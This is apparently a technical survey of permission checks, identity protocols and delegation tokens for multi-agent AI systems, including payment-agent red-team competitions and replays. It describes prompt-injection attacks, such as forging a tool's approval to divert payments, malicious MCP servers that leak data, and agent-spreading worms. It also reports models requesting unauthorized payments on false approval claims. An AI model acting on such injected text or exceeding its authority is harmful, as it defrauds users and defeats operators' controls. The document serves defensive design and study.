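Progent assumes that the user's request is honest. It cannot stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several acceptable ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules; a deterministic check applies a bad rule every time.

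### The Open Agent Passport and its payment tests

The Open Agent Passport stores an agent's permissions in a signed record. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) describes a research agent whose passport allows it to fetch web pages from certain domains, read files and make payments of up to 5,000 dollars each. Before every tool call, a check confirms that the passport is active and lists the requested kind of action. It then looks for a policy covering that action, refuses the call if there is none, and otherwise tests the call's arguments against the limits in the passport. The specification also lets the check refer a decision to a person, but the version Uchibeke tested did not yet do this.

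The median decision took 53 milliseconds on a remote server, excluding network time. A local version took 174 milliseconds because it had to start a separate Python program. Both delays are small compared with the seconds a model typically needs to produce a call.

Uchibeke tested the system through a public competition in which people tried to talk a banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

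The check was in place at both levels, so the drop from 74.6% to 0% does not measure the effect of adding it. At the easiest level, the policy allowed payments to anyone, and the check approved 581 of the 586 calls that reached it. At the hardest level, the policy allowed no payments. The 0% result shows that no participant got around the check by persuading the model, but a banking agent that can't pay anyone is of little use. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

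A later study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), isolates the effect of the check much better by replaying 4,371 attacks from the competition against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the check. The three middle levels allowed payments within set limits. One allowed payments of up to $2,500 each to any of three approved recipients. The other two each had a single approved recipient and a lower maximum, and one of these also required an audit code.

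| Middle levels | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Replays with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Replays that paid a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The two columns don't contain exactly the same replays, because some runs with the check were incomplete. Among the 68,970 cases where the same model received the same attack in the same form under both conditions, 105 led to a forbidden payment without the check and none did with it. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the check prevented forbidden payments by refusing particular requests, not by discouraging the models from paying.

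The models had already followed the recipient list in more than 99.8% of replays, and five of the fourteen never broke it. All 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 competition sessions in the sample, and 67 came from a single session. Uchibeke does not treat the 69,297 replays as independent evidence because attempts within a session resemble one another. Counting sessions instead gives a more cautious upper limit of 0.38% per session on the failure rate with the check.

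The most productive attack, used in 103 attempts, put a forged result from the tool that verifies recipients in the attacker's message, as though the tool had already approved the payee. When replayed with their full conversations, these attempts caused 111 of the 140 forbidden payments and succeeded against seven models. A check outside the model helped because it compared the recipient with the list and did not use the conversation, so the forgery had no effect on it.

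These results cover payments in a simulated bank and do not test calls from one agent to another. Every message came from an attacker, so the results also do not show how often the check would refuse an action that a task legitimately needs (a false denial). The check could not determine whether a payment to an approved recipient was justified. At the level with audit codes, the models made a payment request in 79.4% of replays without the check, almost always to the approved recipient. Uchibeke did not determine how many of those payments a real bank would have wanted to make.

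Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system, so independent replication would be valuable. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a competing design, notes that the passport authenticates the agent but not the person behind each message. In the office, the passport could confirm that the orchestrator had requested a payment, but not which employee wanted it.

### Where to put the check

An operator can place checks in the agent framework, at a gateway in front of the tools, in the operating system or on the network. These locations differ in what information the check can use and how an attacker might bypass it.

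| Place | Information available | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The calling agent, the tool and its arguments | Programs that a permitted tool starts, and everything if an attacker controls the framework |
| Tool gateway | The caller's credentials, the remote tool and its arguments | Built-in tools and connections that avoid the gateway |
| Operating system | The files, programs and network connections that a process uses | Harmful use of a permitted file or service |
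| Network | The destination, and sometimes the contents of the request | Local actions, and data sent to a permitted destination |

The framework is usually the best place for rules about links and arguments, because it has access to both the calling agent's identity and the call's contents. Several products let developers add a check there. Uchibeke connected the passport system to the coding agent Claude Code through its PreToolUse hook, which runs before each tool call and can block it. The LangChain and CrewAI frameworks have similar hooks, and the coding tool Cursor has one for shell commands. The passport can also list permitted MCP servers.

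Such a hook can also restrict which agent may call which, if the framework exposes each agent to the others as a tool. A call to the payments agent is then an ordinary tool call, and the allowed links between agents can be listed alongside the allowed tools. If agents instead read one another's messages in a shared conversation, there is no tool call to trigger the hook, so the framework has to control which agents receive each message. A2A's enterprise guide requires agents to enforce authorisation before sensitive actions but, as Uchibeke notes, does not specify how.

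A gateway is a separate program between the agents and their tools. It can apply the same rules to agents built on different frameworks, and it keeps working if an attacker takes over an agent's own process. AWS sells AgentCore Gateway, which blocks every call that no rule permits once an administrator attaches a policy engine. A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it, so the operator also has to close any direct connections to the tools. Shi and colleagues found the same limit when they ran Progent as a proxy, which required no changes to the agent's code but could not check tools built into the agent.

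AWS's rules use Cedar, an open-source language for authorisation. As HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains, Cedar denies by default, a prohibition overrides a permission, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The language has no loops, so evaluation is fast. The entry for the payments agent could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit(
  principal == Agent::"orchestrator",
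  action == Action::"transfer",
  resource == Agent::"payments"
) when {
  ["Northern Paper", "Harbour Print"].contains(context.payee) &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 500
};
```

The guidance from AWS and SANS also names Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine with its own rule language, Rego. Neither engine checks that the amount it receives is the amount the bank will transfer, and neither can stop a call that never reaches it, so the surrounding code must do both.

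A default-deny engine can also end up enforcing a blocklist. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an insurer that wants to keep policyholders from seeing a summary of all claims. The example's first rule permits every authenticated user to call every tool on the gateway, and its second forbids policyholders from getting the summary. These rules do what the insurer wanted, but if somebody later adds a tool for deleting claims, every authenticated user can call it until somebody writes another rule to forbid it. To keep the benefit of default deny, the administrator would have to permit each tool by name.

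### Declared permissions for tool servers

A check on the call cannot control what a tool does after it starts. Bühler and colleagues describe an MCP server advertised as looking up places on Google Maps. Its code appears to contact Google, but builds a different internet address from lists of numbers and sends the request there. The agent calls the right tool with ordinary arguments, so the call passes the argument rules. Many MCP servers run with all the privileges of the user who started the agent, so a malicious one can also read that user's files.

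AgentBound limits a server's access to the rest of the computer. Each server has a manifest that lists the resources it needs, such as particular files, network destinations or passwords. The idea comes from Android, where an app declares which parts of the phone it uses. A separate program called AgentBox runs the server and blocks access to anything the manifest does not list. With a manifest that allows only Google's address, the false maps server could not contact the attacker.

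To test whether manifests are practical, Bühler and colleagues generated them automatically from the source code of the 296 most popular MCP servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. The developers who replied confirmed that the available permissions covered everything their servers needed, and judged 80.9% of the manifests correct without changes. Errors in the rest matter because missing permissions break the server and excess permissions allow access it doesn't need.

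In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats and added 0.6 milliseconds on average. It does not address attacks that stay within the declared permissions. A mail server needs access to mail, so a malicious one could misuse the messages it is supposed to handle. AgentBound also does not address hostile text that changes the model's reasoning, unless the text leads a server to access files, the network or other parts of the system.

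Operating-system limits matter most for the office's code runner. A framework can check the command that starts a program, but it has little control over what the program does next. In security guidance that Uchibeke cites, NVIDIA calls application-level controls insufficient for this reason and recommends running such programs in fully virtualised environments.

### Outbound network lists

An outbound network list permits connections to certain destinations and blocks the rest. The payments agent might reach only the bank, and the report writer might have no network access. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends starting every agent without network access. If an agent needs access, the list should name exact hosts and avoid wildcards, which would admit every address under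 a domain. The agent must not be able to edit the list. Thakker would therefore keep network rules in the firewall, where they still apply if an agent gets around its own policy.

Package registries are a common gap in allowlists. A code runner often needs to install software libraries, so administrators add the public registries to the list. Anyone can publish to many of these registries, so the agent can download an attacker's code from a permitted host. Thakker recommends using an internal repository instead, where the organisation can hold back new releases and packages that nobody has reviewed.

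A network allowlist is also a weak defence against leaks to a permitted host. An agent can put confidential text in the part of a web address that normally contains a search term. The request goes to an approved site, and an attacker who can read that site's logs, or has an account there, may be able to collect the text. Filters catch some of these requests, but Thakker doesn't rely on them and would require a person's approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or takes a consequential action.

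For agents that operate a web browser, checking network traffic can work better than checking the agent's own actions. Such an agent clicks at points on the screen, and a rule that permits clicks at certain coordinates does little to limit what the agent can do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the requests the browser sends to a website. With information from the site's developers, it can distinguish a request to read a comment from a request to post one. In a test that Uchibeke cites, it blocked all 12 simulated prompt injection attacks, with 7 to 15% added delay. Twelve attacks are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

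### The gap between the check and the action

The system checks a call slightly before running it. If something changes in between, the system may carry out an action it never approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Suppose the orchestrator asks to pay Northern Paper, and the check finds that name on the approved list. The payments agent then looks up Northern Paper's account number in a file that other agents can edit. If an attacker has replaced that number with their own, the money goes to the attacker even though the name was approved. To prevent this, the check should look up the account number in a protected list and pass on that exact number, and the call to the bank should use it without another lookup. Similarly, if the check approves a tool by its hash, the system has to run the copy with that hash, not whichever version the tool's name refers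 to by then.

When a person must approve a call, the time between checking permission and running the call can grow from milliseconds to hours. For a payment, the person should see the exact payee and amount, and the system should run the call exactly as approved or ask again if it changes. The system should also repeat the permission check just before running the call, in case the permission has expired.

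Calls that arrive together can exceed a quota. Suppose the office limits payments to 500 a day, and two requests for 300 arrive at the same time. If the system checks both before recording either one, each appears to fit within the limit, and the office pays 600. To prevent this, the code has to check the remaining amount and reserve the payment in one indivisible step.

Claude Code has had related timing errors. It asks users whether they trust a project before it works on the project's files. Rashidi reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had answered. A separate flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, allowed a malicious project to send out data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust. A safe design reads nothing from the project that could start a program or open a network connection until the user has agreed.

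## How do agents prove who they are and pass on limited authority?

An agent usually proves its identity to an enforcement point with a pair of cryptographic keys. It signs its messages with a private key, and the enforcement point verifies the signatures with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the caller has the private key, but not whether a hostile web page has taken control of the agent or whose request the agent is carrying out.

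An agent may keep the same name and key even if it could only read a calendar last month and can make payments today. Its operator therefore has to record more than a key. Surapani and colleagues recommend an identity record that lists the running agent, its operator, the person who authorised it, its tools, its scope and the period for which its authority is valid. They also recommend a new approval whenever somebody adds a tool or changes a tool's interface.

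### Registration and contact rules in SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested *SAGA*, a protocol that identifies agents and limits which other agents each one may contact. It is meant for agents that belong to different people and run on their personal devices, so no single company controls both ends of a conversation. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents.

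A person first registers with an email address, a passphrase and a certificate, which is a signed statement from a trusted organisation that a public key belongs to that person. An outside identity service confirms that the person is human, so an agent cannot register copies of itself. The person can then register agents under names such as alice@company.com:calendar_agent, along with each agent's device and network address.

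Each agent has three kinds of keys:

- A connection key proves the agent's identity when it opens an encrypted connection. SAGA uses TLS, the protocol that also secures ordinary web traffic.
- A long-term access-control key ties the permissions that other agents issue to this particular agent.
- A batch of one-time keys allows other agents to start contact with it. Each key works for one introduction.

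The agent keeps its private keys, and the Provider stores the matching public keys. The owner signs the agent's details, and the Provider checks that the name and address are unique before adding its own signature.

The owner also writes a contact policy, an allowlist of the agents that may start a conversation. Each rule contains a name pattern, in which an asterisk matches anything, and the number of one-time keys that a matching agent may use. Syros and colleagues give this example, whose owner we can call Carol:

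| Agents that match | One-time keys |
|---|---|
| alice@company.com:calendar_agent | 15 |
| *@company.com:calendar_agent | 10 |
| *@company.com:* | 25 |
| bob@mail.com:* | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the first three rules. The most specific rule takes precedence, so the agent gets 15 keys, even though the third rule would give it 25. An agent that matches no rule gets no keys (default deny). To block an agent that would otherwise match a rule, Carol can add a rule for that agent with a value of −1.

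The policy identifies agents by name, but the Provider verifies only the email address in that name. The user chooses the part after the colon, so any employee could register an agent that sends mail and call it a calendar agent. The limits also apply to each agent separately, so an employee whose calendar agent has used its 10 keys could register another agent under a new name and get up to 25 more under the third rule. The only overall limit is the number of one-time keys that Carol has uploaded, and an agent that uses many of them leaves fewer for everyone else.

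### One-time keys and access tokens

Suppose Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Carol's agent. The exchange runs as follows:

1. Alice's agent asks the Provider for access to Carol's agent. The Provider checks Carol's policy and whether Alice's agent has any keys left.
2. The Provider sends back the address and public keys of Carol's agent, including a single one-time key, and subtracts one from the remaining number.
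3. Alice's agent verifies Carol's signatures on this information and connects to Carol's agent. Each agent checks the other's certificate.
4. Alice's agent presents the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own registration. Carol's agent verifies both.
5. The two agents compute a secret key that they share with nobody else.
6. Carol's agent creates an access token, encrypts it under the shared key and sends it to Alice's agent.
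7. Alice's agent attaches the token to each request, and Carol's agent checks it every time.

Step 5 uses a method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret without ever sending it. Both know a large prime number $p$ and a base $g$. Alice's agent has a long-term secret $a$ and has published $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by $p$. Carol's agent has a secret $s$ for this one-time key and has published $g^s \bmod p$. Each raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret:

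$$(g^s)^a \equiv (g^a)^s \equiv g^{as} \pmod p.$$

With toy numbers $p = 23$, $g = 5$, $a = 6$ and $s = 15$, the public numbers are 8 and 19. Alice's agent computes $19^6 \bmod 23 = 2$, and Carol's agent computes $8^{15} \bmod 23 = 2$. An eavesdropper would see 8 and 19 but would need one of the secrets, $a$ or $s$, to get 2. Finding a secret is easy with numbers this small but infeasible at the sizes used in practice. The SAGA implementation uses an elliptic-curve version of this method with 256-bit secrets. Another function converts the result into the encryption key $K$.

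The token is

$$\text{token} = \text{Enc}_K(N,\ t_{\text{issued}},\ t_{\text{expire}},\ Q_{\max},\ \text{PAC}),$$

where $N$ is a random number, the two times mark its period of validity, $Q_{\max}$ is the number of requests it allows, and PAC is the public access-control key of Alice's agent. Carol's agent rejects a request if the token belongs to another agent, has expired or has no requests left. Both agents discard the token when the task is finished. The Provider takes no part in these requests and does not relay the conversation.

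If each token allows 10 requests, Alice's agent can make at most $15 \times 10 = 150$ requests before Carol has to raise its limit, or fewer if some tokens expire unused.

### What SAGA limits when an agent is compromised

A stolen token is useless by itself, because Carol's agent compares the PAC inside it with the caller's key. A thief who also has the private keys of Alice's agent can use the token for up to 10 requests before it expires. With those keys, the thief can also do anything else Alice's agent can do, including asking the Provider for another one-time key. The thief can therefore make all the requests that remain of the 150, unless somebody blocks the agent first.

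The same limit applies if a web page hijacks Alice's agent without stealing anything. The agent still has its keys, its tokens and its place in other people's contact policies. SAGA doesn't detect the hijacking, but it issues one-time keys individually, so the attacker must return to the Provider after each token, and Carol can cut off the supply of keys if she notices something wrong.

Many attacks need no more than ten requests, and a false payment may need only one. Zhang and colleagues allowed their worm at most eight exchanges in each attempt to infect another agent, so an attempt would fit within a single token. SAGA's quotas slow an outbreak that requires many contacts, but they do not restrict what an agent can ask for.

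It is also unclear how quickly blocking takes effect. According to the security analysis, a token stops working once the victim removes the attacker from the contact list. But the check on each request covers only the token's holder, expiry and quota, and doesn't involve the Provider, which holds the list. Unless the receiving agent also discards the token, a blocked agent may be able to keep using it until it expires or its quota runs out.

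Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks on their implementation. Seven failed, including attempts to connect without a certificate, use an expired token, use someone else's token, and contact an agent whose policy did not allow it. In the eighth, a hostile agent used its own valid token, and the system accepted its requests up to the limit, as designed. These tests check that the protocol follows its rules, but they don't measure how well it contains prompt injection.

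They also had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, compile an expense report and write a blog post. All the agents completed their tasks. The table gives the times in seconds, with one agent in Asia, the other in Europe, the Provider on the US west coast and 10 requests per token:

| Task | Model | Model time | Network time | Added by SAGA | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 | 0.8 | 0.165 | 0.3% |
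| Expenses | GPT-4.1 | 26.9 | 1.3 | 0.165 | 0.6% |
| Blog post | Qwen-2.5 72B | 363.6 | 1.3 | 0.165 | 0.05% |

The network delays are estimates from measurements between those regions. Most of the added time is the trip to the Provider, since the cryptography takes about 7 milliseconds. For $m$ requests, the total is

$$\text{added time} = (\text{round trip to Provider} + \text{cryptography}) \times \left\lceil \frac{m}{Q_{\max}} \right\rceil,$$

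where the brackets mean rounding up. At 0.165 seconds per renewal, 100 requests would cost 1.65 seconds with 10 requests per token and 16.5 seconds with one. A larger quota saves time and gives an attacker more requests between renewals. Faster models would make the delay a larger share of the total, but it would probably still be small. The tests do not cover an agent that runs out of keys in the middle of legitimate work, which is a likelier source of trouble.

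### What A2A provides and what it leaves to the operator

A2A, Google's protocol for connecting agents, has no central service like the Provider. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), in the current version an "agent card", the file in which an agent publishes a description of itself, may carry a digital signature. To check the signature, the client puts the card's fields into a standard order and format and verifies the signature over the result, so any change to the card's contents makes the check fail.

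Attackers have two main reasons to tamper with a card. They can divert work to themselves by copying a trusted agent's card and changing only the address. They can also put instructions in a skill's description, which the client's model may read and follow. A signature reveals changes to a genuine card, but an attacker can sign a false card with their own key. As Ghumare points out, the client has to decide separately whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. Even when the signer is honest, the client learns little from the signature about how the remote agent works. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools are built.

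The protocol also protects the receiving agent, whose card lists the kinds of credentials it accepts. The caller attaches one to its requests. Google's 2025 text left the caller to get these credentials outside the protocol. Version 1.0 requires an authorisation check on every operation, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, an open-source project on agent infrastructure. For example, a caller that asks for a list of tasks gets only those it is allowed to see. Knowing a task's ID does not give access to it, and the reply should not reveal whether a forbidden task exists.

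A task can also pause because the agent needs a credential or a person's approval. Suppose the office's payments agent belongs to another company and needs approval for a large transfer. It marks the task as requiring authorisation and explains why, and the orchestrator can pass the request up to the employee. Any credential should be sent directly to the agent that asked for it, because every agent in the chain could read one sent through the conversation. Pausing the task does not itself authorise anything, and an approval given during one pause does not automatically cover later messages on the same task.

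A2A defines where the checks belong, but the operator has to supply the allowlist, the request limits and the list of trusted keys. There is no standard registry of agents, so an operator that wants one has to build or buy it. SAGA supplies a registry, a policy and a request limit, but it requires everyone to trust the same Provider and does not yet have a way for several Providers to cooperate.

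### Why a sub-agent should get less than its parent

After two agents have identified each other, one may give the other part of its work. The simplest arrangement is to let the sub-agent use all its parent's permissions, but this loses the benefit of dividing the work, because a sub-agent that only has to summarise a document could also change it. Surapani and colleagues describe how authority can drift as a task passes along a chain. The orchestrator gives the sub-agent a shortened description of the job, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies its software but not the user. The tool can then verify the caller but cannot check what the user agreed to.

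EdgeCitadel, a system for running agents across several machines, prevents a sub-agent from gaining permissions in this way. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, give its rule. When a parent $p$ starts a task on a child agent $c$, the child's scope must satisfy

$$\text{Scope}(c) \subseteq \text{Grant}(c) \cap \text{Scope}(p).$$

$\text{Grant}(c)$ is the set of permissions that the administrator allows this agent to have in any task, and $\text{Scope}(p)$ is what the parent may do in the current one. Each permission names a type of action and its target. Suppose that

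$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Scope}(p) &= \{\text{read invoices},\ \text{read mail},\ \text{pay}\},\\
\text{Grant}(c) &= \{\text{read invoices},\ \text{run code}\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The only permission in both sets is reading invoices, so that is the most the child can receive. The parent may give it less, such as access to a single invoice.

The child agent's permissions must be limited by both the parent's scope and the administrator's grant. If only the parent's scope applied, the parent could give the child permission to pay, which the administrator never intended the child to have. If only the administrator's grant applied, the child could become a confused deputy by running code for a parent that isn't allowed to run code itself.

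Since the rule applies at every step, no agent in a chain can have a permission that the first agent lacked. The same holds for all the descendants of $p$ taken together:

$$\bigcup_{v \text{ below } p} \text{Scope}(v) \subseteq \text{Scope}(p).$$

This helps when permissions are dangerous in combination. If leaking a report takes two permissions and the task's first agent lacks at least one of them, its sub-agents cannot have both between them. They might still leak the report with help from an agent working on another task, for example through a shared folder.

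In the office, the orchestrator has no tools and cannot transfer money. Under EdgeCitadel's rule, its scope would have to include transfers for it to start a payments task. An orchestrator that handles every kind of request would therefore need almost every permission in the office. The operator can reduce the danger by giving each request its own scope, so that an orchestrator summarising a web page has no payment permission to pass on, but somebody then has to work out the right scope for each request.

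A program on each machine, the site daemon, enforces the limits. Agents hold no passwords for the message system or for devices, and must send every request through the daemon. It refuses tasks outside the permitted scope and stops those that exceed their deadline or quota. For registered actions, such as operating a device, it checks the permission again just before acting, which shortens the time between check and action. EdgeCitadel also runs Airlock, a controller that contains faults after an alert. The main experiments in *AIRLOCK* measure that containment, so they are weak evidence of how many attacks the scope rule would stop by itself.

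### User credentials, agent credentials or both

An agent that connects to a bank or a mail server needs a credential that the service accepts. It can use the user's credential, its own, or one that identifies both.

Suppose Alice may read personnel files and make payments of up to 1,000. She asks the payments agent, which has a payment limit of 500, to pay a bill for 320.

| Credential | Whom the service identifies | Main weakness |
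|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Alice | A hijacked agent can pay 1,000 or read personnel files, and the records attribute it to Alice |
| The agent's | The payments agent | Anyone whose request reaches the agent can use its 500 limit, including people who may not make payments |
| Both | Alice and the payments agent | The service has to understand and check both identities |

Borrowing the user's credential is easy because existing services already accept it, but it gives the agent far more than it needs. The agent's own identity produces clearer records and allows an operator to shut down one agent without locking Alice out. By itself, however, it leaves the service with no way to tell Alice from an intern. If the service identifies both and also receives the limits of the task, it can permit only what all three allow:

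$$\text{Permitted} = P(\text{user}) \cap P(\text{agent}) \cap \text{Scope}(\text{task}).$$

Here the result is a payment of at most 320.

This formula would be too strict if it applied to everything an agent does. Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that its users had no right to change. Similarly, the payments agent may need to write to an audit log that Alice cannot edit. It should use its own credential for the log and the combined credential for Alice's payment. The code around the model should choose between them, because hostile text could cause the model to choose the more powerful one.

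### Tokens that carry limited authority

Most services handle delegation with OAuth, a set of standards that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The person approves the access, an authorisation server issues a token, and the application presents the token to the service. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1.

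An ordinary OAuth token has broad permissions with names such as "email.send". It does not say who may receive the mail, what the mail may contain or which task it serves. Two extensions reduce this problem. Rich Authorization Requests can add structured details of a single transaction. Token exchange lets a service or agent trade one token for another that it can use on the user's behalf at the next service. With both, the payments agent might receive a token with these contents:

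```
user:      Alice
agent:     payments agent
service:   company bank
action:    transfer
payee:     Northern Paper
amount:    at most 320
expires:   in 10 minutes
```

Token exchange is a useful point at which to remove permissions, but it removes them only if the authorisation server has a rule requiring it. Surapani and colleagues rate OAuth's support for chains of several agents as partial. They also find no widely adopted vocabulary for describing a task's purpose or the chain of agents behind it, so two companies may be able to exchange tokens but interpret the limits differently.

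Macaroons, another kind of token, let an agent narrow its own authority before passing it on, without going back to the issuer. The issuer signs an identifier with a secret key $K$. Each holder can add a restriction, called a caveat, and compute a new signature from the old one:

$$\sigma_0 = \text{MAC}_K(\text{identifier}), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{MAC}_{\sigma_{i-1}}(\text{caveat}_i).$$

MAC is a function that produces a short code from a message and a key, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. If the orchestrator has a token for making transfers, it can add the restrictions "only to Northern Paper" and "at most 320", then send the result to the payments agent. The service recomputes the whole sequence of codes from $K$ and rejects the token if anyone has removed or altered a restriction. The payments agent can add more restrictions, but it cannot recover the earlier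 code it would need to remove one. This protection fails if the orchestrator also reveals its original token, for instance by leaving it in a shared folder.

Many tokens work for anyone who has them, like the key in Saltzer and Schroeder's comparison. To make a stolen token less useful, the issuer can tie it to a cryptographic key and require the caller to prove that it has that key, much as SAGA does. AAuth, a draft protocol from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, June 2026), requires the caller to sign every request with such a key. The signature also protects the request from changes in transit.

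An agent also needs a credential to request its first token. Surapani and colleagues recommend a separate start-up identity, which authenticates the software but has no authority to act. The system grants authority later, for a particular request, after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. An attacker who steals only the start-up credential still has to pass those checks.

No finished standard covers all of this for agents. A July draft from the IETF (2026) on agent authentication and authorisation applies existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. One of its aims is to identify what those standards lack. The draft may change or never become a standard.

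### Who may speak, authorise and act

Even with reliable identities and narrow tokens, an operator can mistake the right to deliver a message for the right to approve the requested action. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, represent these rights separately. Their communication graph $G_C$ shows which agents can deliver messages to which others. The structure $G_A$ lists the groups of signers who can approve each action. The execution graph $G_E$ shows which agents can ask a tool to carry out an action and whether the tool checks for approval first.

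In one example, an agent passes on a false message that a $100 expense claim has been approved. That agent may be allowed to deliver the message but not to approve the payment. The agent that receives it may be allowed to request the payment, but the payment tool should still refuse unless the request includes valid proof of approval. The tool checks that the proof has the required signatures, refers to this exact claim and action, and is recent enough.

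Zhu and colleagues define the "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. If $\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the collection of groups that can approve action $x$, then

$$\kappa_A(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|.$$

If any one of three managers can approve the expense, the cut is 1. If two of the three must sign, the groups are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and the cut is 2. Adding messengers does not change the cut, since they cannot sign.

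One experiment compared what models requested with what the tool carried out when the proof of approval was invalid:

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The design guarantees the zeros in the last column, because the tool refuses every invalid proof. The requests are more informative because they show that two of the models would have caused many unauthorised payments if the system had relied on their judgement. After each of 257 refusals, Zhu and colleagues told the model the true state of the claim, and it chose a safe next step every time. This shows how the models respond to correct information, but it doesn't show whether they would have found that information themselves.

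Telling a model that a message came from a verified source was not a reliable substitute for checking its authority. Whether the source was unsigned or verified, Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the action on a false claim, while Llama requested it in 98.3% of false-claim trials. For Nemotron, a verified source cut requests on false claims from 50% to 0%, but requests on true claims fell by about as much, so the model had become less willing to act rather than better at recognising false claims. In an earlier test, by contrast, messages with both a verified identity and delegated authority increased requests on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and Nemotron, with similar increases on true claims.

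Zhu and colleagues found that a message's route between agents made little difference if its wording stayed the same. Across four models, none of 27 comparisons reached their threshold for a large effect, which was at least 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, one route led to 33.3 percentage points fewer unjustified actions than another with GPT-5.4, but 6.7 points more with Llama. An allowlist of links controls which agents can pass a message on, but not how they reword it, so approval for an action should be a signed record that the tool checks directly.

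Requiring more signatures can also make a system less useful. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude requested the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. In a test with Llama, false claims led to the action every time the attacker controlled enough signers and never otherwise. But Llama was the only model to pass a preliminary screening based partly on its behaviour, so this result mainly confirms that the rule works as defined. All these experiments used simulated tasks, so they do not show how often such failures occur in real systems.

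The authority cut also assumes that signers who are not compromised never approve unsupported false claims, which is doubtful for language models. In the hijacking experiments, benign agents accepted and repeated a false error report without anyone stealing their keys. If the office required signatures from two agents that had both read the same false invoice, that one document could lead both to sign, and the real cut would be 1. A second signature adds more protection if it comes from a person, or from a program that compares the account number with a record the invoice cannot change.

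## How far can an attack spread along permitted links?

An operator can work out the worst case from the allowlist alone by following the links outwards from each agent. Let $\text{Reach}(u)$ be the set of agents that a message from agent $u$ could reach over permitted links, including $u$ itself. If the mail reader may send to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator may send to the payments agent, the payments agent is in the mail reader's reach even though no allowlist entry connects the two directly. To find the set, a program starts with $u$ and repeatedly adds every agent that a member of the set can send to, stopping when a pass adds no new agents.

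### Reach in the six-agent office

If each of the six agents in the office could message every other, each would have five outgoing links, for a total of $6 \times 5 = 30$. In this arrangement, called a full mesh, an attacker who captures one agent can reach the other five in one step.

In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, the other five agents exchange messages only with the orchestrator. This takes 10 links, five in each direction. But the worst case doesn't improve, because a compromised web reader can still reach every other agent through the orchestrator.

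To reduce reach, the operator has to remove some of the links that carry results back. Suppose the web reader sends its output only to the report writer, which calls nobody and writes a report for an employee to read. The report writer takes its work from the web reader, so the orchestrator no longer calls it. Eight links remain:

- The orchestrator can send to the web reader, the mail reader, the code runner and the payments agent.
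- The mail reader, the code runner and the payments agent can send to the orchestrator.
- The web reader can send to the report writer.

A compromised web reader can now reach two agents, itself and the report writer. If the orchestrator kept its direct link to the report writer, there would be nine links, but no agent's reach would change, because the orchestrator can already get a message to the report writer through the web reader.

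The operator can treat the mail reader the same way by replacing its link to the orchestrator with one to the report writer. The table shows how many agents an attack can reach from each starting point, including the starting point itself.

| Starting point | Full mesh | Hub-and-spoke | Web output to report writer | Web and mail output to report writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
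| Web reader | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Mail reader | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Report writer | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Code runner | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Payments agent | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total reach** | **36** | **36** | **27** | **23** |
| Links | 30 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The total is misleading because it gives every agent the same weight. Attackers mostly get in through agents that read outside text, and they care more about the payments agent than the report writer. If only the web output is diverted, a false invoice in the inbox can still lead to a transfer. In the last column, neither the web reader nor the mail reader can reach the payments agent, so the drop from 27 to 23 matters more than its size suggests. This setup also means that the orchestrator never receives the contents of invoices, so an employee has to read the report and request the payment.

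All these figures describe the worst case, in which every agent that receives a malicious message acts on it. If each step instead had an independent one-in-two chance of success, an attack from the web reader on the payments agent would succeed one time in four through the orchestrator and one time in two over the direct link in a full mesh. So the hub makes an attack harder, and it also gives the operator one place to check most messages. But the steps are not really independent, because agents often run on the same model and text that works on one may well work on the next.

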